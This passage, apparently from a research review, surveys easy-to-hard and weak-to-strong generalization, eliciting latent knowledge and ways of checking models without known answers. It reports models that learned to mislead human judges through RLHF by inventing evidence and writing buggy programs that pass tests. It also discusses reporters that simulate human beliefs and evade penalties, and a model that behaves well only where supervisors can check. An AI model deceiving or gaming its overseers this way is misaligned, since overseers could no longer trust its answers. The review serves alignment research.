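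### Ensembles and mixed training

Unlabeled hard problems can show which distinctions the model makes on them, and labeled easy problems can help identify the one that corresponds to truth. To combine the two, Canavan and colleagues trained a single probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on hard problems and the supervised loss on easy ones. They also tried an ensemble of 128 or 256 candidate probes, giving more weight to those that did well on the number comparisons. In a version without labels, they weighted the candidates based on whether each agreed with the rest of the ensemble.

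These methods sometimes helped, but none was reliable on any of the three complications. Only some ensembles made predictions that matched factual accuracy more closely than political leaning, and those ensembles didn't solve the similar problem with online comments.

The study doesn't show how well easy-to-hard probes could do with better training data. Canavan and colleagues relied mainly on one easy set of number comparisons, which differ from worked solutions in much more than difficulty. They report that adding other sets of simple statements made little difference in preliminary tests with the added features, but those statements were also very different from word problems. Labeled solutions to GSM8K's shortest problems would have been a closer match. They also chose the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary GSM8K problems. That choice required correct answers, and the layer may not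 have been the best one for the easy-to-hard probe.

The experiments are also limited by the models they used. Canavan and colleagues used only Llama 3.1 models with no training after pretraining, and the newest models in the other experiments also date from 2024. None of the studies let the model write out its reasoning before the probe read its activations. Written reasoning might help with the problem Poulis and colleagues identified, because the text could hold the intermediate results.

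## Learning what labelers would say instead of what is true

In a clean set of easy data, every label is both true and what a labeler would say. A model can therefore fit the labels equally well by reporting the truth or by predicting the labeler. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, argue that this could make easy-to-hard generalization fail even when the model has worked out the answers to the hard questions. They call a model that reports the truth as it understands it a direct translator, and one that reports what a person would believe a human simulator.

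### One question, two kinds of answer

The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A prediction model takes camera footage and a plan and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then chooses a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of those might fool the camera instead of protecting the diamond.

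The developers therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on scenes that people can label with confidence, then rely on it for the others. These are the answers in three scenes:

| What happens | Labeler's belief | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | It is in the room | Yes | Yes |
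| A thief carries it out in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, then takes the diamond | It is in the room | No | Yes |

People can label the first two scenes correctly, but those labels don't distinguish the two reporters. In the third scene, the predictor must represent the trick somehow to predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the theft. The human simulator doesn't use that information. If the system chooses plans by using a human simulator to judge whether the diamond is safe, it may favor plans that fool the camera.

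### What training might favor

Both reporters fit the easy labels equally well, so the result depends on which one training is more likely to produce. Simplicity seems to favor the direct translator, which only has to locate the predictor's representation of the diamond, while a human simulator has to reproduce human reasoning about the whole scene. But if the predictor represents the world in very unfamiliar terms, the translation could be more complicated than the human reasoning.

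Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Their imaginary observers see only how many cells are alive in each large block and think in terms of objects that move or flicker. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. A human simulator needs only the observers' rules about how objects behave, and the length of those rules grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator is simpler.

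Limiting computation could also favor either one. A direct translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already computed, while a human simulator has to compute what a person would infer from the footage. But if that inference is easy, it takes a fixed amount of computation however large the predictor becomes, while translating may take more as the predictor grows.

During pretraining, a language model learns many facts about the world because they help it predict text. The text also contains people's mistakes, so learning what people believe helps too. A reporter could use that knowledge to simulate people instead of learning to do so from scratch.

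When labelers share a mistake, training favors a model that copies it, as with noisy hard labels. Even a few such errors in the easy data give a perfect human simulator a better training score than a perfect direct translator.

According to Christiano and colleagues, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is clearly tolerable if an honest reporter needs only 10,000 training examples. They suggest penalizing an answer only when people are confident it is wrong, training an AI critic to point out possible mistakes, and rechecking the few examples that most affect the reporter's behavior. They consider label errors more manageable than the problem that training could produce a human simulator even if every label is correct.

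*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves formal versions of both claims. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every fully capable agent simulates the evaluator. This follows almost directly from the paper's definition of a capable agent as one that earns the best possible feedback. If the evaluator is perfect in training but makes mistakes elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator, provided that training doesn't favor some equally capable agents over others. For example, a model trained on correct verdicts about simple programs could learn to predict what an engineer would say, and then approve programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

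The second theorem establishes a possibility but not its likelihood. In practice, training produces some rules more readily than others, as the experiments on low-degree rules showed, but nobody knows whether this makes models more likely to learn what is true than what labelers would say.

### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues consider a series of remedies and reject each one if they can describe a single coherent case in which it would fail. A rejected remedy is therefore not guaranteed to work, but it might still work on most real models.

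The first proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulates the observers would get these scenes wrong. But a reporter that simulates a more careful observer could get them right. If people know of 100 weaknesses in the camera and the operator exploits the ninth, a reporter that checks all 100 will find it. That reporter would still miss a trick based on physics that no human understands.

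*Split Personality Training* (2026) uses a similar principle to train an honest persona in a language model. An outside model writes the training data after seeing the hidden instructions behind biased and unbiased responses. The persona can't learn its task just by imitating a reviewer who saw only the responses, because that reviewer wouldn't know the instructions. The counterexample still applies to facts that nobody involved in producing the data knows.

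A second proposal is to use AI assistants to teach people more about the world, so that they can label harder scenes. But explaining what the predictor knows to people may take far more computation than training the predictor did, whichever assistant is used.

People could instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts the footage best, an approach known as imitative generalization. This avoids having to rediscover everything through science, but the best model may not include familiar concepts. If it describes only fields and particles, people may not know how to use it to decide whether there is a diamond in the room.

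The remaining proposals keep the same labels and penalize some feature of the human simulator:

- **Complexity.** Training could favor shorter reporters, but in cases like the Game of Life, the human simulator is shorter.
- **Computation.** Training could favor faster reporters. This fails if the training scenes require only easy human inferences, although Christiano and colleagues think harder scenes might give the direct translator a lasting advantage.
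- **Reliance on late results.** A direct translator can answer once the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, whereas a human simulator seems to need the finished footage. But suppose a thief disables the camera first and steals only if nobody can notice. The reporter can tell what people will believe before the predictor has worked out whether the theft happens.
- **Working with many predictors.** Changing the predictor's internal representations breaks a direct translator, but a human simulator needs only the predicted footage. Developers could therefore penalize reporters that work with many predictors. A human simulator could avoid the penalty by recognizing its own predictor and giving nonsensical answers with any other.
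- **Inconsistency.** In two nearly identical scenes, a human simulator might report tampering only in the one where people can see it. Comparing the answers could expose this, unless the reporter learns to tell a false story that is consistent across scenes.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator can also get this reward, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that a person would find plausible.

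*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead conditions a language model on the quality of the oversight during training. The hope is that the model, when asked to in deployment, will answer as an ideal evaluator would. But the model could take "ideal" to mean the best human evaluator, who may still be wrong.

### Evidence from trained models

Models learn their supervisors' mistakes. When Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones, the strong models began overfitting to the weak labels before they had gone through the training data once. They hadn't yet seen any example twice, so they couldn't have memorized individual labels through repetition. More likely, they were learning to predict the weak models' errors.

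In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) warn that simple filtering to remove wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions, so that the strong model generalizes poorly to hard ones. This is presumably because weak supervisors make most of their mistakes on hard questions. On two mathematics benchmarks, a two-stage method that improved both the labels and the questions recovered up to 100 percent of the performance gap for some models.

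The experiment by Wen and colleagues is the best-known evidence that training for human approval can produce convincing wrong answers. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Its rewards came from a reward model trained either on human judgments of the same task or on general human preferences. In the programming task, a model of similar size wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people tend to check programs with a few simple tests.

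The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. These are the results before and after reinforcement learning:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
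| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than a coin toss. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, and wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a judge wrote. Models trained with correctness as the reward became more accurate and misled people much less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed rewards were responsible.

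But the rewards may have been more flawed than Wen and colleagues intended. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the reward models for the reading task weren't given the passage. The model in training was given such a short extract that 86 to 88 percent of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models had no way to check its answers.

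The critics supplied the missing text and repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer Llama model that wrote out its reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, while in the original experiment it had stayed around 50 percent. When they kept the newer model but removed the text, accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short, but they didn't retrain that model.

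The original study is therefore poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. The human judges did have the passage, so their errors still show that these models became more persuasive. The reading task also accidentally came to resemble a research question that nobody can evaluate, because the reward could depend on how convincing an argument sounded but not on whether it was correct.

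None of these experiments trained a model only on clean easy labels. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) comes closer, with a test that separates what is true from what sounds true. The prompt contained correctly labeled examples that were obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan." The test claims were common misconceptions or surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The correct labels didn't determine whether a model followed truth or what sounded true. The paper reports that models switched back and forth between the two during pretraining, so more pretraining didn't steadily solve the problem. Fine-tuning on many clean labels might give a different result than putting examples in a prompt.

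### Questions on which every labeler is wrong

Clean easy labels don't directly reward a model for copying labelers' mistakes, as noisy hard labels do. Current models trained on clean easy labels often answer hard questions correctly. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, training on third-grade science questions recovered 57 percent of the possible improvement on college questions. A model that had learned to answer like someone with a third-grade education would not have improved that much. Christiano and colleagues themselves consider it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions will answer harder ones honestly, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening.

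But the labels in those experiments came from answer keys written by people who know college science too. A model that had learned to give experts' answers could score as well on the college questions as one that had learned to report the truth. Surprising facts about Mercury don't distinguish the two models either, since astronomers know those facts. The models would differ only on questions that experts get wrong, and there an expert's answer key would mark the true answer as incorrect.

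Suppose a laboratory in 1975 had trained a model on reliably labeled medical questions and then asked it what causes most stomach ulcers. Doctors at the time blamed stress and excess acid, but the main cause was a bacterial infection. Even if the model had found signs of the infection in patients' records, it could have answered "stress and acid", and doctors would have marked it correct.

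## Combining easy labels with weak supervision and assisted oversight

A laboratory that can't reliably label its research questions can train a model on easier problems that it can label correctly, as in easy-to-hard generalization, but the model may learn a rule that doesn't fit the research questions. The laboratory can also train on the research questions themselves using fallible labels, as in weak-to-strong generalization, though the model may then learn the labelers' mistakes.

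The two kinds of label fail for different reasons, so each can make up for a weakness in the other. In the earlier two-input example, clean easy labels couldn't distinguish the correct rule, x1·x2, from "answer x1", because x2 was always 1. Suppose the laboratory adds inputs where x2 is −1, and a random 20 percent of their labels are wrong. The correct rule matches 80 percent of the new labels and "answer x1" matches 20 percent, so even these poor labels are enough to choose between the rules. But if the labelers answer x1 on hard inputs, their labels support the wrong rule.

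### The first weak-to-strong experiments

Burns and colleagues introduced weak-to-strong generalization in December 2023, using base models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. These are the shares of the gap between the teacher and a correctly trained student (the performance gap recovered, or PGR) that ordinary fine-tuning closed:

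| Task | PGR | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 yes/no language tasks | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss |
| Choosing the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% with some teachers close in size to the student | Intermediate-sized models |
| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the responses |

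The third task most resembles how developers train assistants, and it had the worst results. In chess, some students with much weaker teachers scored below their own zero-shot performance, a loss that PGR may not show.

The confidence loss lets the student disagree with its teacher. Instead of training the student to match the teacher's probability, it uses a mixture:

Target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's own verdict

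The verdict is 1 if the student's probability is in the upper half of its batch of examples and 0 otherwise. Suppose the teacher gives an answer a 30 percent chance of being right, the student's verdict is 1, and α is 0.75, the highest value used for the largest students. The target is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, so the student becomes more confident in its own verdict. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The half-and-half split also assumes that about half of the answers are right, and a laboratory may not know whether that is true of its research questions.

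How much a student improves on its teacher depends on how easy the teacher's mistakes are to copy. When Burns and colleagues made the mistakes random, students far outperformed their teachers. When they put the teacher's answer in each prompt, so that the student could repeat it, PGR fell to 0.2 percent with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.6 percent with the confidence loss. Larger students copied fewer mistakes in the main experiments, but their pretraining had not trained them to predict small models' outputs. They may copy human mistakes more readily, because pretraining trains them extensively to predict what people write.

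The same paper tested easy-to-hard generalization by training models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, with a maximum rating of 800 to 1,300 depending on the experiment. The models generally improved on puzzles somewhat harder than the training puzzles, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated 2,000 or higher, they did about as well as before training or slightly worse. On language tasks, models trained on the same number of correct labels generally did better when the training set included harder examples, although large models often did well with easy ones. In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues describe students as generalizing correctly "even to hard problems where the small model failed." That description fits the language results, where the students trained on labels for problems of every difficulty, better than the chess results.

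### Weak teachers in 2025 and 2026

Later results for the simple methods have been less encouraging. EleutherAI, a research group, tried several variants, and only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error, which show that a poor teacher limits the student and that training too long makes the student overfit to the teacher's labels.

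A method from July 2026 avoids copying the teacher altogether. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, start with a small model that has improved through reinforcement learning. They compare its probabilities before and after that training and reward a larger model for moving in the same direction:

Reward for a token = log(probability after training) − log(probability before training)

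Suppose the training raised the small model's probability of starting to check its answer from 10 to 20 percent. The reward is log 2, or 0.69, so the larger model becomes more likely to check too. If the small model used a clumsy method 60 percent of the time both before and after training, the reward is zero and doesn't encourage the larger model to use that method. The larger model writes its own solutions, and a penalty keeps it from moving too far from its original behavior.

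On the 2024 AIME competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter student initially scored 56.7 percent and its 1.5-billion-parameter teacher scored 51.3 percent. Ordinary imitation of the teacher lowered the student's score to about 50 percent, while the new method raised it to 63.1 percent. With this teacher, all three students improved on both the 2024 and 2025 problems, by 3.2 to 10 points. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the consistent improvement is stronger evidence than any single gain.

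The small model in this experiment was weak, but it had learned from automatic checks of whether answers were correct. The result therefore shows that a stronger model can reuse what a weaker one learned from good supervision, but not whether it can overcome bad supervision. Feng and colleagues also found that training on longer responses could hurt. A 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 48.8 percent when trained on responses of up to 2,000 tokens, but 45.6 percent with up to 6,000. They think this may be because the small model's probabilities become unreliable late in a long response, when the text is unlike anything it would write.

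### Hard labels from a teacher trained on easy problems

A laboratory can combine easy labels with weak supervision by training a small model (the teacher) on the easy labels, having it label the hard problems, and training a large model (the student) on both sets. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested this in *EnsemW2S* with a 7-billion-parameter student and either one 3-billion-parameter teacher or an ensemble of up to five. Each new teacher trained on the same easy questions but concentrated on the parts of the answers that earlier teachers got wrong. To label a hard question, the ensemble averaged its teachers' predictions, giving more weight to the more accurate teachers.

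The comparison includes a student trained only on the easy labels, so it shows how much the fallible labels add. These are the scores on hard multiple-choice questions from grade-school science (ARC), cause-and-effect reasoning (QuaRTz) and mathematics (Math-MC):

| Questions | Ensemble of teachers | Student, easy labels only | Student, with one teacher's hard labels added | Student, with the ensemble's hard labels added | Hard-label ceiling |
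|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 45.8% | 45.4% | 45.4% | 46.7% | 51.2% |
| QuaRTz | 82.0% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Math-MC | 37.0% | 49.0% | 55.9% | 59.7% | 60.9% |

Easy labels alone recovered 66 percent of the supervision gap on ARC, 84 percent on QuaRTz and 65 percent on Math-MC, measured from the student's score before training. Adding the ensemble's labels raised these figures to 74, 94 and 97 percent. This is some of the clearest evidence that combining the two approaches can beat easy labels alone, but the benefit varied widely, and on ARC one teacher's labels added nothing.

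The Math-MC result is surprising because the ensemble got only 37 percent of the hard test questions right, yet its labels raised the student's score by almost 11 points. The ensemble's mistakes may have been too scattered for the student to learn. The student may also have gained from practice on the style of the hard questions, regardless of the labels. A control with random labels on the same questions would help separate these explanations. The paper also reports the ensemble's advantage over a single teacher on Math-MC as 1.17 points, but its table gives 3.88, and 1.17 is the gap between the student and the ceiling.

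People, rather than a model, could supply the fallible labels. The closest evidence comes from He and colleagues, who found a very small gain from mixing subproblems that had fairly clean labels with hard problems that had noisy ones.

### Climbing in rungs

The next step is to repeat the process. A laboratory could train a model on level 1, have it label level 2, train on those labels, have the new model label level 3, and so on. Each jump in difficulty is small, which should help because transfer is best between neighboring levels. But losses multiply. If accuracy on each level is 95 percent of accuracy on the level below, ten rungs leave 0.95¹⁰, or 60 percent, of the original accuracy:

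| Retained per rung | After 5 rungs | After 10 rungs | After 20 rungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

Smaller rungs don't automatically solve this, because the laboratory needs more of them. If it replaces ten rungs that each retain 95 percent with 20 that are half as large, each new rung has to retain more than 97.5 percent for the change to help.

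The table assumes constant retention, which is a simplification. A student that corrects some of its teacher's mistakes would do better than the table shows, and one that learns those mistakes and adds its own would do worse. The small transformers that started with correct labels for 16-digit addition learned to add 100-digit numbers over 84 steps with almost no loss of accuracy, but only because addition works the same way at every length and the models were nearly perfect at each new length.

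Burns and colleagues tried intermediate steps in model size, placing two models between the teacher and the final student. In chess, accuracy then kept rising with the size of the student instead of leveling off. Language tasks improved only slightly, and predicting people's preferences didn't improve. Chess was also the task where PGR fell as the student grew relative to its teacher, so it had the most to gain from smaller steps. The difficulty of the problems stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate labels would remain as problems got harder.

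### Adding hard problems without labels

Hard problems can be useful even if nobody labels them, because the correct answers should fit together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, published in June 2025, use this idea in a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM). It searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

Score = α × Σ log P(each label, given all the other labeled examples) − number of contradictions

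The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests they all follow one concept. The second term penalizes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to a math question as correct. Without it, the method could get a high score by giving every example the same label. The search starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the model's most probable label, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score. Early on, it sometimes also keeps changes that don't, so that it doesn't settle too soon on labels that no single change would improve.

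Llama models fine-tuned on these labels did almost as well as models fine-tuned on correct ones, scoring 77.0 against 78.1 percent at judging GSM8K solutions and 90.9 against 92.0 percent on questions about common misconceptions. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another Anthropic reward model rated it about the same on average as an assistant trained with human labels, higher for chat and safety but lower for mathematics and programming. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were especially good for the last two. If so, a laboratory should keep using human labels where people can judge answers well and use consistency-based labels elsewhere.

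The closest this study came to a combination was an experiment that started the search with correct labels instead of random ones. Accuracy was about the same on average and varied slightly less between runs. The search can change its starting labels later, which may be why correct ones made so little difference. The starting labels came from the same task, so the experiment didn't test whether labels from easy problems help with hard ones.

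Labels might be more useful if the search couldn't change them. Wen and colleagues created a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because that preference wasn't part of the model's concept of a good poem. A few fixed labels on obvious cases could teach the model the preference. Canavan and colleagues used fixed labels in this way when they trained probes on both easy labels and the consistency of hard answers, though the probes were still unreliable.

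### Making more problems easy to label

Scalable oversight methods are meant to extend the range of problems people can label. In critique, a model points out possible flaws in an answer, so a reviewer who would have missed a bug in a long program only has to check the line the model flagged. In decomposition, a person or model splits a problem into parts simple enough to judge. In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and the judge focuses on the step where they disagree.

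Weak supervision and assisted oversight would reduce how far a model has to generalize from easy labels. Suppose people can reliably label levels 1 to 3 and the target is level 9. If the model keeps 95 percent of its accuracy with each added level, it keeps 74 percent over the six levels from 3 to 9. If critiques let people reliably label level 5 as well, only four levels remain, and the model keeps 81 percent. But assistance can introduce errors. If a solution has 20 parts and a reviewer judges each one correctly 98 percent of the time, the chance of judging all 20 correctly is only 67 percent. A persuasive but mistaken critic could also make people confident in wrong labels, and the laboratory would then treat hard problems as if they were easy.

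Ansh argues in an Alignment Forum post that researchers should treat scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization as a single research direction. Scalable oversight improves the labels, and weak-to-strong methods improve what a model learns from whatever labels it gets, so a developer can use both. Researchers can also compare them on the same test by withholding known answers and seeing which method or combination performs best. The argument applies equally to easy labels, since they are another way to get good behavior on problems that people can't judge.

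One of the post's proposals is close to easy-to-hard training. A person reads the model's critiques of two responses, compares the responses, and records how confident they are. The developer then trains a reward model only on the confident comparisons, or on all of them with a confidence loss. Burns and colleagues had tried a similar filter without critiques, keeping the 5 to 20 percent of labels in each class that the weak teacher was most confident about. The filter helped when the labels were about 60 percent accurate, but not when they were 70 to 80 percent accurate. Discarding uncertain labels removes mistakes but also most of the hard examples.

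In another proposal, a person splits a task among several copies of a weak model, and the developer trains a stronger model to imitate the combined result. The developer adds random noise to the labels to make the stronger model less likely to learn the combined system's particular mistakes. Burns and colleagues had also tried adding noise, but it didn't improve the final results. According to Agrawal and colleagues, an earlier attempt to combine scalable oversight with ensembles on yes/no language tasks had limited gains. The argument that these approaches are compatible is convincing, but a combination may not do much better than its parts.

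Ansh also suggests training on subjects that are as difficult as the target but easier to judge. For example, a laboratory could train a model on cryptography, where he thinks people may be able to supervise it well, and hope that the skills carry over to AI safety research. He expects this change of subject to be easier for the model than a jump in difficulty. The comparison on Raven's matrices in GENIES suggests the opposite, but general instructions and visual patterns have much less in common than two fields of computer science.

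### Shared blind spots

Agreement between a student trained on easy labels, a critic and a consistency search may not amount to three independent pieces of evidence, because all three may use the same pretrained model, and a mistake in that model can cause errors in all of them. Suppose two methods are each right on 80 percent of yes/no questions. If their mistakes are independent, an answer they agree on has a 94 percent chance of being right. If both methods get the same 15 percent of questions wrong and their other mistakes are independent, agreement raises the chance only from 80 to 83 percent.

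ICM shows how this could happen. Wen and colleagues found that its labels gave better results than equally accurate labels whose mistakes were random. They think this is because ICM's labels match the model's understanding of the task. That helps when the model understands the task correctly, but if it has a misconception, its labels will consistently support that misconception. The ensemble in *EnsemW2S* has a similar limitation, because its members start from the same model and train on the same easy questions.

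Combining methods can help even when they share a model. On Math-MC, the student improved on its easy-label score even though its teachers came from the same Qwen2.5 family. When methods disagree, at least one must be wrong, so people can spend their limited time on those questions. To estimate how far to trust agreement, a laboratory can count how often its methods make the same mistake on the hardest problems with known answers. It can also reduce shared mistakes by using critics from a different developer, although models that learned from much of the same text may still share misconceptions.

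A model that deliberately misleads its supervisors would be a more serious problem. Ansh notes that such a model could tell which problems people can check, behave well on those, and misbehave on the rest. Methods that rely on the model could then look good on every problem with a known answer. He proposes having one team train models to sabotage a method while another team tries to keep the method working. But he doubts that this would be a fair test of some weak-to-strong techniques, and says it is unclear how anyone could be confident that they work on such a model.

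## Checking the method where nobody knows the answers

Every experiment described so far used correct answers to its hard problems, at least to score the model at the end. Open research questions have no known answers, so researchers can't compute the model's accuracy, the hard-label ceiling or the supervision gap recovered. They can check the model in several other ways, but each one works only for some questions or catches only some errors.

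### Experts who stay out until the end

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed testing oversight methods on models that are more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get good answers out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the result. Researchers call this sandwiching. Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in 2022 with an unreliable chat assistant, using answer keys instead of experts.

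To test easy-to-hard generalization this way, researchers could train a model on exercises labeled by schoolteachers and have physicists grade its answers to college problems. The test requires that nobody use the physicists' answers to make any choice about the method. Several earlier experiments break this rule, because the researchers used correct answers to hard problems to decide when to stop training, which layer to probe or which curriculum settings to report. A laboratory without those answers might therefore get worse results than these studies did.

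Sandwiching can't reveal a mistake that the experts share. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who believed that an aether carried light. In sandwiching, the graders also know more than the model, and a model that surpasses every expert may make different kinds of mistakes.

### Extending the trend beyond the labels

A laboratory can also sort its labeled problems into tiers by difficulty, train on the easy ones, and measure accuracy up to the hardest tier that anyone can label. It can then extrapolate the trend to harder problems. If accuracy is already falling steeply, the method probably won't work on much harder problems. A gentle decline suggests that the method will keep working, but it is much weaker evidence than a steep decline is of failure.

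Suppose people can label tiers 1 to 6. One possibility is that the model's error rate starts at 4 percent and rises by two points per tier. Another is that it starts at 4.5 percent and doubles every three tiers. The model's accuracy would then be:

| Tier | Labels available | Errors rise steadily | Errors double every three tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| 2 | Yes | 94.0% | 94.3% |
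| 3 | Yes | 92.0% | 92.9% |
| 4 | Yes | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| 5 | Yes | 88.0% | 88.7% |
| 6 | Yes | 86.0% | 85.7% |
| 8 | No | 82.0% | 77.3% |
| 10 | No | 78.0% | 64.0% |
| 12 | No | 74.0% | 42.9% |

The curves differ by at most one point where labels exist. With 600 test questions per tier, the sampling error on a score near 90 percent is about 2.4 points either way, and reducing it to one point would take about 3,500 questions per tier. Holding out tier 6 to test the forecast doesn't help, because both curves predict about 86 percent there. By tier 12, however, one curve predicts about 75 percent accuracy and the other less than 50 percent.

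The laboratory also can't place unsolved problems on the scale, so it can't tell whether its research questions belong at tier 8 or tier 12. Accuracy doesn't have to follow a smooth curve, either. One of Bansal and colleagues' maze networks did well on moderately larger mazes but failed completely on even larger ones. Published results on language models are too sparse to favor any curve. The decline in SGR that Hase and colleagues found, for instance, is based on three levels of training data.

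### Answers that arrive later

Researchers can test a model on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, such as who will win an election or what an experiment that nobody has run will show, and score its predictions when the results come in. No labeler could have supplied these answers during training. But only the questions that experts got wrong will distinguish a model that reports its own best estimate from one that predicts what experts would say.

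It takes many forecasts to measure how reliable a model is. If a model gives each of 100 unrelated events a 70 percent chance and 62 of them happen, the shortfall could be luck, because even if the model were perfectly calibrated, the count would fall anywhere between 61 and 79 about 95 percent of the time. Events in the same field are usually related, which makes the real uncertainty larger.

The results may also come too late, since a long medical trial can outlast several generations of models. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing a model on research completed after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The answers then exist but can't have been in the training data. Older models have earlier cutoffs, so there is more research to test them on, but they are also less capable. This approach favors questions that people were about to answer anyway, which are probably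 easier than those that stay open for decades.

### Answers that contradict each other

Researchers can compare a model's answers with each other even when they can't compare them with the truth. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr did this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found that a strong chess engine sometimes gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that some sports records would get worse over time, which a record can't do. A model making bail decisions granted bail to one defendant only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

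Contradictions in a model's answers can be used to calculate its minimum error rate. Suppose a laboratory asks a model whether each of 100 claims is true, then asks separately whether each one is false. If the model answers yes to both questions for eight claims, one answer in each pair must be wrong, so at least eight of its 200 answers, or 4 percent, are errors. The actual error rate could be much higher, because the model could be consistently wrong about the other 92 claims.

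A model that simulates human judgment could pass a check for contradictions by consistently reporting what people believe. Rewarding the model for passing this check during training would also make the check less useful as a test, because the model could learn to avoid contradictions without becoming more accurate.

### Training proxies that nobody can validate

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the lack of known answers is especially serious when AI agents do alignment research. Much of that research consists of what they call fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. On some of these tasks, human judgment is also systematically wrong. One example is judging how much evidence experiments on small models provide about whether a new, more capable model is secretly pursuing its own goals.

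Developers can't reliably reward good work on such a task, so they may train on a proxy, a related task that is easier to supervise. In the paper's example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent that learns the proxy may come to understand what drives models' behavior, which would help with the true task. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent could predict their results perfectly and still design bad experiments. Developers would have to judge the designs to find out, and they can't do that reliably.

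The paper proposes two ways to validate a proxy. One is to understand generalization well enough to predict which proxies will transfer, without measuring performance on the true task. The theorems on easy-to-hard generalization are far from allowing such predictions, because they apply to simplified models or assume some transfer. The other is to use scalable oversight to judge performance on the true task. Developers could then train on those judgments directly, but Bowkis and colleagues think it may be more efficient to train on the proxy and use the oversight method to check the result.

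Oversight methods usually split a hard judgment into easier ones, but combining them is difficult when the evidence is correlated. For example, ten papers that each suggest a model is safe may all be wrong if they assume the same mistaken theory of how models behave. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing protocols don't handle this problem satisfactorily.

Bowkis and colleagues also respond to the suggestion that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will carry over to fuzzy ones. Models already write well even though good writing has no clear criteria, which might seem to support the suggestion. But people can judge writing fairly reliably, so they think models learned to write well from feedback on similar tasks, not through transfer from checkable ones. If so, good writing is poor evidence that models will do well on tasks that people misjudge.

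Most of the experiments they propose need a fuzzy task with a known answer. They suggest tasks that experts can judge and other people can't, as in sandwiching, or research completed after the model's cutoff. Their proposals include:

- training agents on different proxies and comparing how well they do on the completed research;
- giving an agent the notes, code and meeting records from a past project and comparing its progress with that of human researchers;
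- testing whether agents can forecast sets of related events, which requires them to combine correlated evidence;
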